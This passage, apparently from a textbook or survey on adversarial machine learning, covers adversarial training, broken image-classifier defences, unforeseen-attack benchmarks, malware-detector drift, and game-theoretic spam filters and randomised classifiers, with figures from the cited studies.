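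Adversarial training works against the changes it trains on. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs. When an attacker could shift each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255, the ordinary network got 0.0 per cent right and an adversarially trained one got 38.9 per cent. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.1 to 54.5 per cent. Some of that loss is unnecessary if real attackers only want certain errors, which a later section covers.

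### Defences that passed weak tests

The search is not guaranteed to find the worst change, so a defended network may score well only because the search failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all for images. By then nearly all new defences came with some test against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen with perturbations from the sets for which the developers had claimed protection.

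One defence kept only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. This makes the network's scores jump when a picture changes slightly, so the gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0 per cent under attack. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly different versions of each picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent. The network was less robust than it would have been with adversarial training alone.

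Another defence added random noise to each picture and flagged the picture if the network's scores changed by an unusual amount. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4 per cent of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues took the noise into account and altered each picture until its scores matched those of a real picture from another class. The defence detected none of the altered pictures.

Many of the developers tested their defences with attacks that had beaten earlier ones, although *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already urged researchers to design an attack for each finished defence. No single method beat all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a good adaptive attack needs tuning by hand to each one.

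### Why protection stops at the edge of the set

Even a perfect search only covers changes in Δ. The minimax objective doesn't include changes outside Δ, so training may leave the network vulnerable to them. For images, researchers mostly use three kinds of set for Δ. The ℓ∞ set limits how much each pixel can change, so the attacker makes small changes across the image. The ℓ1 set limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot. The ℓ2 set limits the square root of the sum of squared changes and falls between the two.

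Resisting one kind of change can make it impossible to resist another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple artificial problem. For example, suppose each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the class, and 10,000 faint ones. Each faint feature averages +0.02 in the positive class and −0.02 in the negative class, with random variation of about 1. A single faint feature is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but the sum of all 10,000 averages +200 or −200 and has the right sign about 98 per cent of the time.

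An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.04 can change the sum of the faint features from +200 to −200 while hardly affecting the strong feature. An attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can hardly change the sum. An input with a positive strong feature and negative faint features could therefore be a positive input altered by the first attacker or a negative input altered by the second. Because the two cases look identical, any answer the classifier gives will be wrong for one of them, so no classifier can do better than guessing on average across the two attacks.

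Defending against two kinds of change at once is easier on real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on ℓ∞ changes to the small CIFAR-10 pictures. It got 71.0 per cent right against those changes, but only 16.4 per cent when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 for each picture. They then trained a network on whichever of the two changes was worse for each picture, and it got 61.1 per cent right against the same attacker. A separate network trained only on ℓ1 changes got 66.2 per cent right against ℓ1 changes, so they could have hoped for at most about 66 per cent from a single network facing both. On these pictures, a defender who knows both attacks can train against both and lose about five points.

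A classifier trained on two attacks separately can still be vulnerable to a mixture of them. A network trained on both ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts of the whole picture had an accuracy of 65.7 per cent when the attacker used one or the other, but 56.0 per cent when the attacker combined a weaker version of each. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the figures were 83.8 and 62.6 per cent.

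### Tests on attacks absent from training

In these experiments the defender trained on the attacks used in the test, or on their components. Kaufmann and colleagues built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, that forbids this. The current version, which includes networks from 2023, has eight main attacks:

- Wood lays a pattern of concentric rings over the picture.
- Glitch greys the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each.
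- JPEG changes the compressed form of the picture.
- Gabor covers it with patches of striped noise.
- Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons.
- Pixel makes it blocky.
- Elastic warps it.
- Snow adds snowflakes.

Each attack has settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and the program tunes them by gradient descent against the network under test. These are therefore worst-case snowflakes, which do far more damage than random ones. The benchmark's score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks:

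UA2 = (1/8) Σ Acc(A), summed over the attacks A.

| Network and training | Unaltered pictures (%) | ℓ∞ attack, 4 steps (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial (ℓ∞) | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial (ℓ2) | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ViT-base, adversarial (ℓ∞) | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
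| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

Adversarial training gives some protection against unforeseen attacks, and training with ℓ2 perturbations gives more than training with the more commonly used ℓ∞ perturbations. The protection varies by attack. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 classified 23.9 per cent of images correctly under Wood but only 0.7 per cent under Kaleidoscope. DINOv2, a large network trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images without adversarial training, has the best score in the table. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails completely against small changes to pixel values, yet it beats both adversarially trained ResNets on UA2. The models differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate what helped, but it shows that resistance to small pixel changes is a poor guide to resistance in general.

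Combining methods helps too. When Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix, which blends training pictures with complex patterns, to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the UA2 score rose from 37.3 to 45.1 per cent.

Average accuracy across attacks overstates how well a classifier is protected, because an attacker can use whichever attack works. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) reports both average and worst-case accuracy. Its ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network averaged 44.25 per cent across twelve attacks, only one of which it had trained on. When the attacker could pick the most damaging of the twelve for each picture, accuracy was 0.10 per cent. The best variant in the same comparison reached 8.36 per cent.

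Developers cannot predict which unforeseen attacks a given defence will resist. *Position* (2024), a paper calling for more work on resilience to new attacks, lists this as an open problem. It also states that most research on unforeseen attacks covers only changes too slight for people to notice.

### Adding each new attack as it appears

If a defence can't anticipate every attack, developers can update it when a new one turns up. Dai and colleagues set a target for these updates. The classifier may at first do worse against a newly discovered attack, but it must recover within a fixed time without losing its protection against older attacks.

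A CIFAR-10 network was trained first on ℓ2 changes, then on warping, ℓ∞ changes and recolouring, in that order. After the first stage, it classified 69.7 per cent of images correctly under ℓ2 changes and 2.08 per cent under warping. Ten further rounds of training on warping alone raised its accuracy under warping to 54.5 per cent but cut its accuracy under ℓ2 changes to 45.45 per cent. Accuracy under warping then fell to 11.17 per cent after training on ℓ∞ changes and 3.93 per cent after training on recolouring, while accuracy under ℓ2 changes recovered to 66.47 per cent. Against an attacker who could choose among all four kinds of change, the final network scored 2.49 per cent.

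The simplest remedy is to keep training on the old attacks. When Dai and colleagues trained on the worst of all known attacks for each picture at every update, the final network scored 36.02 per cent against the attacker with four choices. They also propose adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ · max over x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂,

where h(x) is the list of scores that the network gives to the classes, x′ ranges over the permitted alterations of x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It discourages the network from changing its scores much when the picture changes slightly. Dai and colleagues prove that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move these scores (plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows). Reducing the movement should therefore help against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

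Before it had trained on any warped pictures, the ℓ2-trained network classified 48.23 per cent of them correctly with the penalty and 2.08 per cent without it. The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than two percentage points but doubled the initial training time. The size of the gain depends heavily on the settings. In a separate comparison with a weaker penalty, accuracy on warped pictures rose from 0.79 to only 17.44 per cent.

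By the end of the sequence, the network with the penalty had lost its advantage. It trained on a sample of the known attacks at each update and scored 34.92 per cent against the attacker with four choices, slightly below the simpler method's 36.02 per cent. Both took about 27 hours in total. The penalty gave better protection during the grace period and quicker updates, which took around three hours each, compared with four to eight and a half hours for the simpler method. A new network trained from scratch on all four attacks took 61 hours and scored 37.44 per cent. On two other collections of pictures, training from scratch did better than updating.

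These updates assume the defender has a program that can apply the new attack to every training picture. A mail provider that has caught only a few examples faces a harder problem, which a later section covers.

The provider also has to notice the attack. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* that defences which are hard to evade can make this harder. If a classifier accepts only inputs that closely resemble legitimate ones, any attack that gets through must also resemble them closely. Such attacks are hard to spot, and hard to separate from legitimate traffic when developers retrain the classifier. Sethi and colleagues propose keeping some informative features out of the classifier so that attackers can't learn to imitate them.

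### What theory guarantees when the set is unknown

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) shows that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm can become robust without anyone specifying Δ. In the paper's first setting, the algorithm has a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either produces a permitted change that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. The algorithm requests an attack on each training example in turn. Whenever an attack succeeds, the algorithm adds the altered example to its data and updates the classifier. It stops when it can go through all the training examples without a successful attack.

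Montasser and colleagues prove that robust learning is possible in this setting if and only if the class of classifiers from which the algorithm chooses is "online learnable". This means that some learner, correcting itself after every mistake, makes at most a fixed number of mistakes on any sequence of examples that some classifier in the class labels correctly. The smallest number that any learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension of the class.

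Suppose a filter blocks every message with more than a certain number of links, and the right cut-off is one of 1,024 possibilities. A defender who always tries the middle of the remaining range halves it with each mistake, and so finds the cut-off after at most ten. If the cut-off can be any real number, the range can always be halved again, and an attacker can cause mistakes forever. Yet such a cut-off is one of the easiest things to learn from random, unaltered examples. Learning to be robust to unknown changes can therefore be much harder than ordinary learning.

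The second setting replaces the oracle with a real attacker, who knows the current classifier and may change methods at any time. After each attack, the defender learns the true label and can update the classifier. Even if the defender knows nothing about Δ, the number of successful attacks, over any length of time, is at most the number of mistakes that the online learner could make. The filter with 1,024 cut-offs would let through at most ten attacks, whatever the spammer did. More unaltered data can't lower this limit much for cut-offs, because the number of attacks an opponent can force grows with the Littlestone dimension even if the defender knows exactly how unaltered inputs are distributed.

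But the guarantee holds only if some classifier in the class labels every altered input correctly, which is impossible when a disguised advertisement has the same features as a genuine letter. The bound can also be too large to be useful. For a linear filter with n yes-or-no word features, a standard counting argument limits the mistakes to n². The Hotmail filters that Lowd and Meek attacked had 290,000 features, so the limit would be 84 billion successful attacks. Montasser and colleagues also note that nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for adversarial training as people practise it.

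### Retraining in rounds

The oracle procedure resembles a more practical method that researchers had already tried on spam. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) describes one version, called RAD. The developer trains a classifier, then works out how the sender of each malicious training example would alter it to get past that classifier. The developer adds any altered versions that aren't already in the training data, labels them as malicious and retrains, repeating these steps until a round produces no new versions.

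In the toy spam filter from the previous section, the spammer's first disguise was to add "meeting", "thesis" and "regards". Once the training data contains spam with those words, the filter gives them less weight as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer might then add "lunch" and "agenda" instead, and the filter is retrained on spam with those words too. The process can end because the training data already contains every disguise the spammer would choose, or because the disguises that still work are not worth using.

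RAD differs from ordinary adversarial training in two ways. It keeps all the old evasions, whereas adversarial training discards each altered input after using it. And its attacker has a cost of change in place of a fixed perturbation set. In the version that Li, Vorobeychik and Chen analyse, the attacker minimises

f(x) + c(x, xᵢ),

where f(x) is the classifier's score for maliciousness, xᵢ is the original example and c is the cost of turning it into x. If the result would still be blocked, the attacker sends the original unchanged. To find good alterations, their program picks one feature at a time, makes whatever change to it helps the attacker most, and starts again from several random points to avoid getting stuck.

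If the number of possible inputs is finite, the process must end, because every round except the last adds at least one new input. The number is always finite with yes-or-no word features, although it is extremely large. In the experiments, the process took between 5 and 20 rounds. With continuous features, it may never end unless the developer sets a limit.

When retraining does stop, the final classifier's loss against the modelled attacker, on the training examples, is guaranteed to be at most its training loss. This is because the training data already contains every alteration that the attacker would make against the final classifier. The training loss includes the loss from all of those, plus the loss from older alterations, which can't be negative. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, describe this as minimising an upper bound on the adversarial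 loss. If the final training loss is low, the classifier does well against the modelled attacker, but a high loss leaves it unclear how well the classifier does. Developers lose the guarantee if they throw away old evasions to keep the training data balanced, or if real attackers find better disguises than the modelled attacker does.

It would be better to calculate the best classifier exactly, but an earlier general method for doing so could handle only 10 to 30 features. Li and Vorobeychik developed a faster exact method for yes-or-no features. They also found that retraining in rounds worked nearly as well and could handle much larger problems.

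Mail providers retrain on last month's spam, which Li and Vorobeychik consider a weak defence because spammers adapt quickly and people have to label a lot of new mail each time. They think adding one batch of artificial attacks and retraining once isn't much better, since the attacker then responds to the new classifier. RAD retrains in rounds to simulate those responses before the filter goes into service. However, it can simulate only the responses that its model of the attacker includes, so twenty rounds of attacks that add words don't train a filter on spam whose text is inside a picture.

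### Detectors that meet later malware

Malware collections offer a different kind of test, because real malware authors made the changes. Researchers train a detector on samples from one period and test it on later ones. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing. These are the results for LightGBM, a detector built from many decision trees. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

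| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 1.9 |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1 | 1.3 |

The other three detectors in the study declined in much the same way. A developer who tested only on apps from the training period would have expected to miss one malicious app in sixty, but would have been missing about half within three years.

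The decline is uneven over time and steeper in some tests than in others. F1 varied by some 28 points between runs and years within each later period. *McNdroid* (2026) trained several kinds of Android detector on samples from 2013 and also found a sharp drop in later years, but results for distant years were not always worse than for nearer ones. On Windows, *AsmRAG* (2026) followed EMBER, a widely used detector, over about 18 months, and EMBER's F1 fell only from 0.948 to 0.905. That period is much shorter than LAMDA's, so the two results don't show that Windows malware changes more slowly than Android malware.

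A detector's score also depends on which period researchers pick. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls this "temporal luck" and proposes averaging over several starting dates. *EXE-Bench* (2026), which tests Windows detectors on programs collected five years after the training data, notes that earlier studies gave each period equal weight regardless of how many samples it contained. A few unusual files in a quarter with few samples could therefore sway the result.

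None of these studies measures how much of the decline is due to evasion. Haque and colleagues list changes in developers' habits, updates to Android and evasion by malware authors as causes. False positives stayed low, so the decline comes mainly from missed malware, not from changes to harmless apps. But detectors may miss a new kind of malware simply because it does something new. The collection covers 1,380 malware families and another 150,000 samples that belong to no known family, so it contains plenty of novelty that may have had nothing to do with evasion.

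The labels also hide some evasion. Haque and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four of the products on VirusTotal flagged it, as harmless if none did, and dropped the rest. Malware that evaded every product would therefore be labeled harmless, and a detector that also missed it would be scored as correct.

The best evidence for treating the two problems separately comes from experiments that measure both. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested malware detectors on later samples and on malware altered by attack programs to evade them. Without countermeasures, the detectors averaged an F1 of 26.7 out of 100 over time, and attacks that used full knowledge of the detector succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. Updating the detectors with newly labelled samples raised the F1 to 49.8, but the attacks still succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time. Adversarial training cut the attack success rate to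 nearly zero but left the F1 at 29.5.

The remedy for drift did almost nothing to prevent evasion, and the remedy for evasion did little about drift. Simply applying both improved accuracy over time, but the attack success rate rose back to about 20 per cent. A method designed to combine them reached an F1 of 49.0 with an attack success rate of 0.6 per cent. That F1 is still poor, and the low attack success rate applies only to the attack programs used in the experiment.

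## A spam filter that anticipates the spammer's cheapest disguise

A mail provider knows how its own filter scores words, so it can work out how a spammer would disguise an advertisement and block the disguised version before anyone sends it. Dalvi and colleagues built a filter on this idea in 2004. They first calculated the spammer's best response to an ordinary filter, then the best filter to use against it. Their method corrects the filter's probabilities directly instead of retraining the filter in rounds.

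### What each side gains and pays

In the experiments, before any deduction for changing the message, the spammer gained 20 units for each spam delivered and nothing for each one blocked. The filter gained 1 for each message it classified correctly and lost 1 for each spam it missed. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each false positive, depending on the experiment. Dalvi and colleagues also allow for the cost of measuring each feature, which is negligible for words in an email but can be large in fields such as counter-terrorism.

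These utilities determine the filter's threshold. With a false-positive penalty of 10, blocking a message x pays if

P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x) > (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5.

The numerator is what the provider loses by blocking a legitimate message instead of delivering it, and the denominator is what it gains by blocking a spam message. With a penalty of 1,000, the filter blocks a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed 500 to 1. The filter estimates these odds with naive Bayes, so their logarithm is a sum of word scores.

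### The cheapest disguise

Call the amount by which a message's score exceeds the threshold its gap. The spammer has to find the changes that

minimise Σ Wᵢ, subject to Σ (fall in score from change i) ≥ gap,

where Wᵢ is the cost of change i. As before, the spammer makes the changes only if delivery is worth more than they cost.

The earlier advertisement with "free", "winner" and "click" has a gap of 4.5. Suppose each added word costs 1 unit. Adding any two words would not close the gap, but adding "meeting", "thesis" and "regards" would, so the cheapest disguise costs 3 units. If delivery is worth 20 units, the spammer adds the words and gains 17. If delivery were worth only 2, the spammer would leave the advertisement unchanged and the filter would block it.

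When every word takes the same effort to add, the spammer can add the words with the lowest scores first. When the effort varies, starting with the change that lowers the score most per unit of effort can be a mistake. Suppose the score must fall by 1.5, one change lowers it by 1.0 for 1 unit of effort, and another lowers it by 1.6 for 2 units. A spammer who starts with the first change ends up making both, when the second alone would have been enough. This is a form of the knapsack problem, for which no known method is fast in every case. Dalvi and colleagues round the scores to whole steps and build a table of the least effort needed for each reduction, using one feature, then two, and so on. The answer is approximate, but finer steps make it as precise as required.

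### The filter's reply

The spammer's changes affect only one of the probabilities that the filter uses, which is how often each message occurs among spam. The corrected value is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam),

where the sum covers every original x that the spammer would send as x′. If x′ already passes the ordinary filter, the sum includes x′ itself, since the spammer has no reason to alter it.

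Suppose past mail contained 900 spams with just the words "free", "winner" and "click", and 10 legitimate messages with the same three words, a ratio of 90 to 1, which matches the score of 4.5. Suppose it also contained 9 spams and 10 legitimate messages with those words plus "meeting", "thesis" and "regards", which matches the score of −0.1. Once spammers add the three extra words, the 900 spams arrive with all six. The filter should then expect 909 spams for every 10 legitimate messages with those six words. The corrected score is about 4.5, and the filter blocks these messages.

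The correction also changes how the filter treats the three-word message. The spammer would have disguised any advertisement of that kind, so a three-word message that arrives undisguised should not be spam. The filter therefore delivers the 10 legitimate messages that an ordinary filter would have blocked.

There are too many possible originals for a filter to check them all. Dalvi and colleagues narrow the search by proving that undoing only some of the changes in a cheapest disguise gives another message with the same cheapest disguise. Without "regards", for example, the six-word message scores 1.1, and its cheapest disguise is the version with "regards" put back. The filter can therefore undo one change at a time to find which words might be part of a disguise. In the experiments, counting only the originals that differ by one change was usually enough. This is plausible because words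 typical of legitimate mail are rare in spam. If "regards" occurs in one spam in 50, the version without it is 49 times as common under naive Bayes.

### Results on real email

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams sent to the same list. Dalvi and colleagues simulated three kinds of spammer. One could add up to 20 words. Another paid by the letter and could add up to 200 characters. The third could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database. These are the results with a false-positive penalty of 10:

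| Spammer's changes | Spam missed, ordinary filter | False positives, ordinary filter | Spam missed, aware filter | False positives, aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Adds words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Adds words, pays by the letter | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Swaps synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

When the spammer added words, every spam got past the ordinary filter, while the aware filter did about as well as if nobody had attacked. With the utilities above, this attack lowered the ordinary filter's average utility per message from about 0.93 to 0.66, while the aware filter's was about 0.94. Swapped synonyms were harder to detect, but the aware filter still caught about two-thirds of the spam. Raising the false-positive penalty to 1,000 increased the aware filter's missed spams to 164 when the spammer added words, but the ordinary filter missed 165 at that penalty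 without any attack.

On a second collection, which had more spam than legitimate mail, the ordinary filter's average utility fell below zero under attack, while the aware filter again caught most of the spam. Filters trained on Ling-Spam did only slightly worse on the second collection than filters trained on that collection itself.

These results show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The simulated spammer used exactly the utilities, costs and kinds of change that the filter's designers had assumed, and always chose the cheapest disguise.

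### When the guess about the spammer is wrong

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, tested what happens if the defender is wrong about the spammer's beliefs. They used 4,601 emails, described by the presence or absence of 54 words, and let the spammer add one word. Whether adding a word is worthwhile depends on how likely the spammer thinks the filter is to catch the result. The standard game-theoretic filter treats that belief as known, and it became less accurate when the spammer's beliefs were far from those it assumed.

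Naveiro and colleagues replace the single assumed spammer with a range of possible ones. Their program draws utilities, costs and beliefs at random, works out what each simulated spammer would do, and counts how often each original turns into the message in question. The corrected probability becomes

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) · P(spammer turns x into x′).

In Dalvi and colleagues' version, the last factor is always 0 or 1. When the filter allowed for a range of possible spammers, accuracy stayed above 87 per cent however far the spammer's beliefs departed from the assumed ones in the tests. But assuming too wide a range lowered accuracy when the spammer behaved as expected. The filter still needed a sensible central guess, and the method becomes slow if the spammer can change many words. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach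 from naive Bayes to other classifiers that output probabilities, including ones with more than two classes.

Dalvi and colleagues also assume that the spammer expects an ordinary filter. A spammer who knew about the aware filter could exploit it by sending the advertisement undisguised. In the example above, the corrected probability of spam for the three-word message is zero, so the filter would deliver all 900 plain advertisements. The same rule implies that, in the add-words experiment, the aware filter would have let through the 387 spams that the ordinary filter caught if the spammer had sent them unaltered, because each had a disguise the spammer would have been willing to use.

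### Why repeated play went back and forth

Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting. In each round, the simulated spammer fitted a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's classifications and disguised the spam to get past that model. The provider then adjusted its filter to the new disguises. When the spammer could add words, the filter's average utility kept alternating between two values, but the filter that anticipated the spammer did better than an ordinary one in every round.

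Suppose the spammer adds the word "meeting" to spam in one round. A model trained on that round's mail no longer treats "meeting" as a sign of legitimate mail, so the spammer switches to other words, such as "lunch" and "agenda". In the next round, "meeting" is again rare in spam but still common in legitimate mail, so it lowers the new model's spam score and the spammer goes back to it. This cycle happens because each model is trained only on the latest mail. Retraining in rounds avoids it by keeping the old disguises in the training data.

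The same thing can happen in adversarial training. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier that the developer retrains fully after each attack. Suppose a feature averages +0.2 in the positive class and −0.2 in the negative class, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.1 and +0.1. The retrained classifier then gives it a negative weight, so the attacker shifts the averages the other way, to +0.5 and −0.5, and the next classifier gives it a positive weight again. Balcan and colleagues prove that, with enough weak features like this and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges.

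Yet this game has a stable outcome, in which the classifier gives the weak feature no weight. If the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.2, its average is zero in both classes and the developer has no reason to use it. If the classifier ignores the feature, the attacker gains nothing by changing the shift. Taking turns fails to reach this outcome, but for linear classifiers the developer can reach it by including the attacker's best shift in the training objective, so that each candidate set of weights is evaluated against the attack that is worst for it.

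### When both sides think ahead

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dalvi and colleagues proved that their game has one when every change either costs one unit or is impossible. They didn't use it in their filter because finding it requires the exact probability of every message, and the number of possible filters is enormous. Ten words allow 1,024 messages, and since a filter can block or deliver each one, there are 2 to the power of 1,024 possible filters.

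Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, found a way to solve a simpler game without searching through every classifier. Their attacker chooses an attack v that brings a reward R(v) and pays a fixed cost c_d if the defender detects it:

attacker's payoff = R(v) − c_d · [1 if detected, 0 if not].

The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also loses from false positives. The attacker keeps the reward even when caught, which fits attacks that do their damage before anyone classifies them. One example from Dritsoula and colleagues is a malicious app that earns money by tricking people into clicking on ads until the app store removes it.

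Suppose a malicious app comes in a mild, a medium and an aggressive version, which earn its author 1, 2 and 3 units. Removal costs the author 4 units of future income. One app in five is malicious. Among harmless apps, 60 per cent look like the mild version, 30 per cent like the medium one and 10 per cent like the aggressive one. Removing a malicious app saves the shop 4 units, and removing a harmless one costs it 2.

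If the shop always removes apps that look aggressive, the author switches to the medium version. Removing aggressive-looking apps then causes only false positives, because no malicious app uses that version anymore. The shop does better to remove medium-looking apps, but then the author switches back. No fixed rule is stable, for much the same reason that play alternated in the spam experiment.

A random rule can be stable. The shop removes medium and aggressive apps a quarter of the time, only aggressive ones another quarter of the time, and nothing the remaining half, so it removes the medium version with probability 1/4 and the aggressive version with probability 1/2. The author can expect 1 unit from the mild version, 2 − 1 = 1 from the medium and 3 − 2 = 1 from the aggressive, and so gains nothing by switching. To keep the shop from gaining by changing its rule, the author also has to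 choose at random, picking the mild, medium and aggressive versions with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Knowing the shop's probabilities doesn't help the author, as long as the author can't predict the shop's choice for each app.

### Why the classifiers to mix are thresholds on the attacker's benefit

Both of the shop's rules remove every app that would earn a malicious author at least a certain amount. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that, in their game, the defender never needs any other kind of classifier. Both sides' payoffs depend only on how likely each attack is to be detected. If the attacker uses two attacks in equilibrium, the more rewarding one must carry the higher risk of detection, since otherwise the attacker would stop using the other. The risk therefore never falls as the reward rises, and the defender can produce any such pattern by choosing at random among reward thresholds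 with suitable probabilities. With 100 possible attacks, the defender has to consider 101 thresholds instead of 2 to the power of 100 classifiers.

The proof also gives most of the probabilities. Between its lowest and highest values, the defender uses each threshold with probability

(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c_d,

where rᵢ is the reward at that threshold and rᵢ₋₁ the next lower reward. In the app example each step is 1/4. The attacker concentrates on the most rewarding attacks and mostly uses them in proportion to how often harmless users behave in the same way. The author in the example uses the medium version three times as often as the aggressive one because three times as many harmless apps resemble it.

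An ordinary learning algorithm looks for the boundary that best separates past attacks from normal behaviour. Here the boundary follows the attacker's rewards, and the data on harmless users determine how low the thresholds go. If the model's rewards and costs are correct, a defender who follows the equilibrium is also guaranteed at least the equilibrium payoff on average, even against an irrational attacker. Dritsoula and colleagues also simulated adding a second feature to a network-intrusion detector. The feature helped a great deal while the attacker was unaware of it, but most of the benefit disappeared once the attacker knew about it.

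### When the attacker's payoffs are uncertain

Ordinary spam filtering doesn't fit this model, because a spammer earns nothing from a message that the filter blocks. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, remove that restriction and allow for several types of attacker with different payoffs. The defender knows what each type would gain from each attack but not which type it faces. If only one type exists and a detected attack earns nothing, the equilibrium probability of detection is

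π(v) = 1 − G / U(v) when U(v) > G, and 0 otherwise,

where U(v) is the gain from an undetected attack v. G is the most that the attacker can expect to make per attempt, since U(v) · (1 − π(v)) never exceeds it. A lower G means smaller losses to attackers but more false positives. With several types, the defender sets a G for each and uses the highest detection probability that any of them requires. To carry this out, the defender draws a number between 0 and 1 for each input and flags the input if π(v) is at least that large.

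Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate this with 284,807 European card payments from 2013, replacing the actual frauds with a simulated fraudster who keeps the full amount if undetected. When blocking a genuine payment cost the bank 0.6 per cent of its value, their method flagged a payment of €700 about 90 per cent of the time, which limits the fraudster to an average of about €70 per attempt. When the cost was 7.4 per cent, it flagged the same payment only about 10 per cent of the time. The classifier used only the payment amount, so no bank would deploy it as it stands. The method's main practical advantage is that the defender has to learn only one number for each type of attacker, however many features the inputs have, and can learn it from labelled examples. But the defender has to know every type's payoffs in advance, which may be as hard as knowing a single attacker's.

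### How much randomising helps

Randomising might also make a classifier harder to copy. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that an attacker can efficiently copy any single classifier that a defender can learn efficiently. An attacker who sees enough inputs with the classifier's answers can treat those answers as labels and run the same learning algorithm. The defender's own classifier fits those labels perfectly, so a perfect fit exists among the classifiers the algorithm can learn.

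If the defender switches at random between two classifiers, no single copy can match both. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which they disagree and p the probability of using the first. The best copy is then wrong on a share Δ · min(p, 1 − p) of inputs, which is largest when p is 1/2. An attacker who finds an input that gets past one classifier still succeeds against the 50–50 mixture with probability

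1 − Δ/2.

If the two classifiers disagree on 10 per cent of inputs, the attacker succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Two accurate classifiers can't disagree often. If each is wrong on 2 per cent of inputs, they disagree on at most 4 per cent, and the attacker succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. In experiments on the Enron email collection, the protection against copying weakened as the defender trained on more messages. Vorobeychik and Li attribute this to the two classifiers becoming more alike.

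Vorobeychik and Li find that an even mixture of two classifiers is best against targeted attacks, in which the attacker crafts one input. Against indiscriminate attacks, which change many inputs without much selection, the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier. They consider spam closer to an indiscriminate attack. Their finding is compatible with the equilibrium results because they start with two given classifiers, whereas Dritsoula and colleagues choose the classifiers to suit the attacker's rewards.

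Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, chose classifiers that were both accurate and hard to fool. They assume that the defender announces the mixture in advance. On three datasets covering card fraud, credit and houses, an even mixture of two decision trees was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. The gain appeared only when changing inputs was moderately difficult, so that people could fool either tree but often not both. Nobody made changes when they were very difficult, and everyone could fool both trees when changes were very easy. Mixing more than two trees added little.

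Keeping a single tree secret worked as well as the mixture at first, and sometimes better. On the card-fraud data, the advantage of secrecy disappeared once the people being classified pooled about 100 of the tree's decisions. The mixture kept its advantage because past decisions don't reveal which tree will make the next one. A spammer who sends a million copies of a message can still count on some getting through, so a random filter deters spam only if it makes the average return too low to be worth the cost.

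## Strategic classification, where the rule is fixed first and people respond

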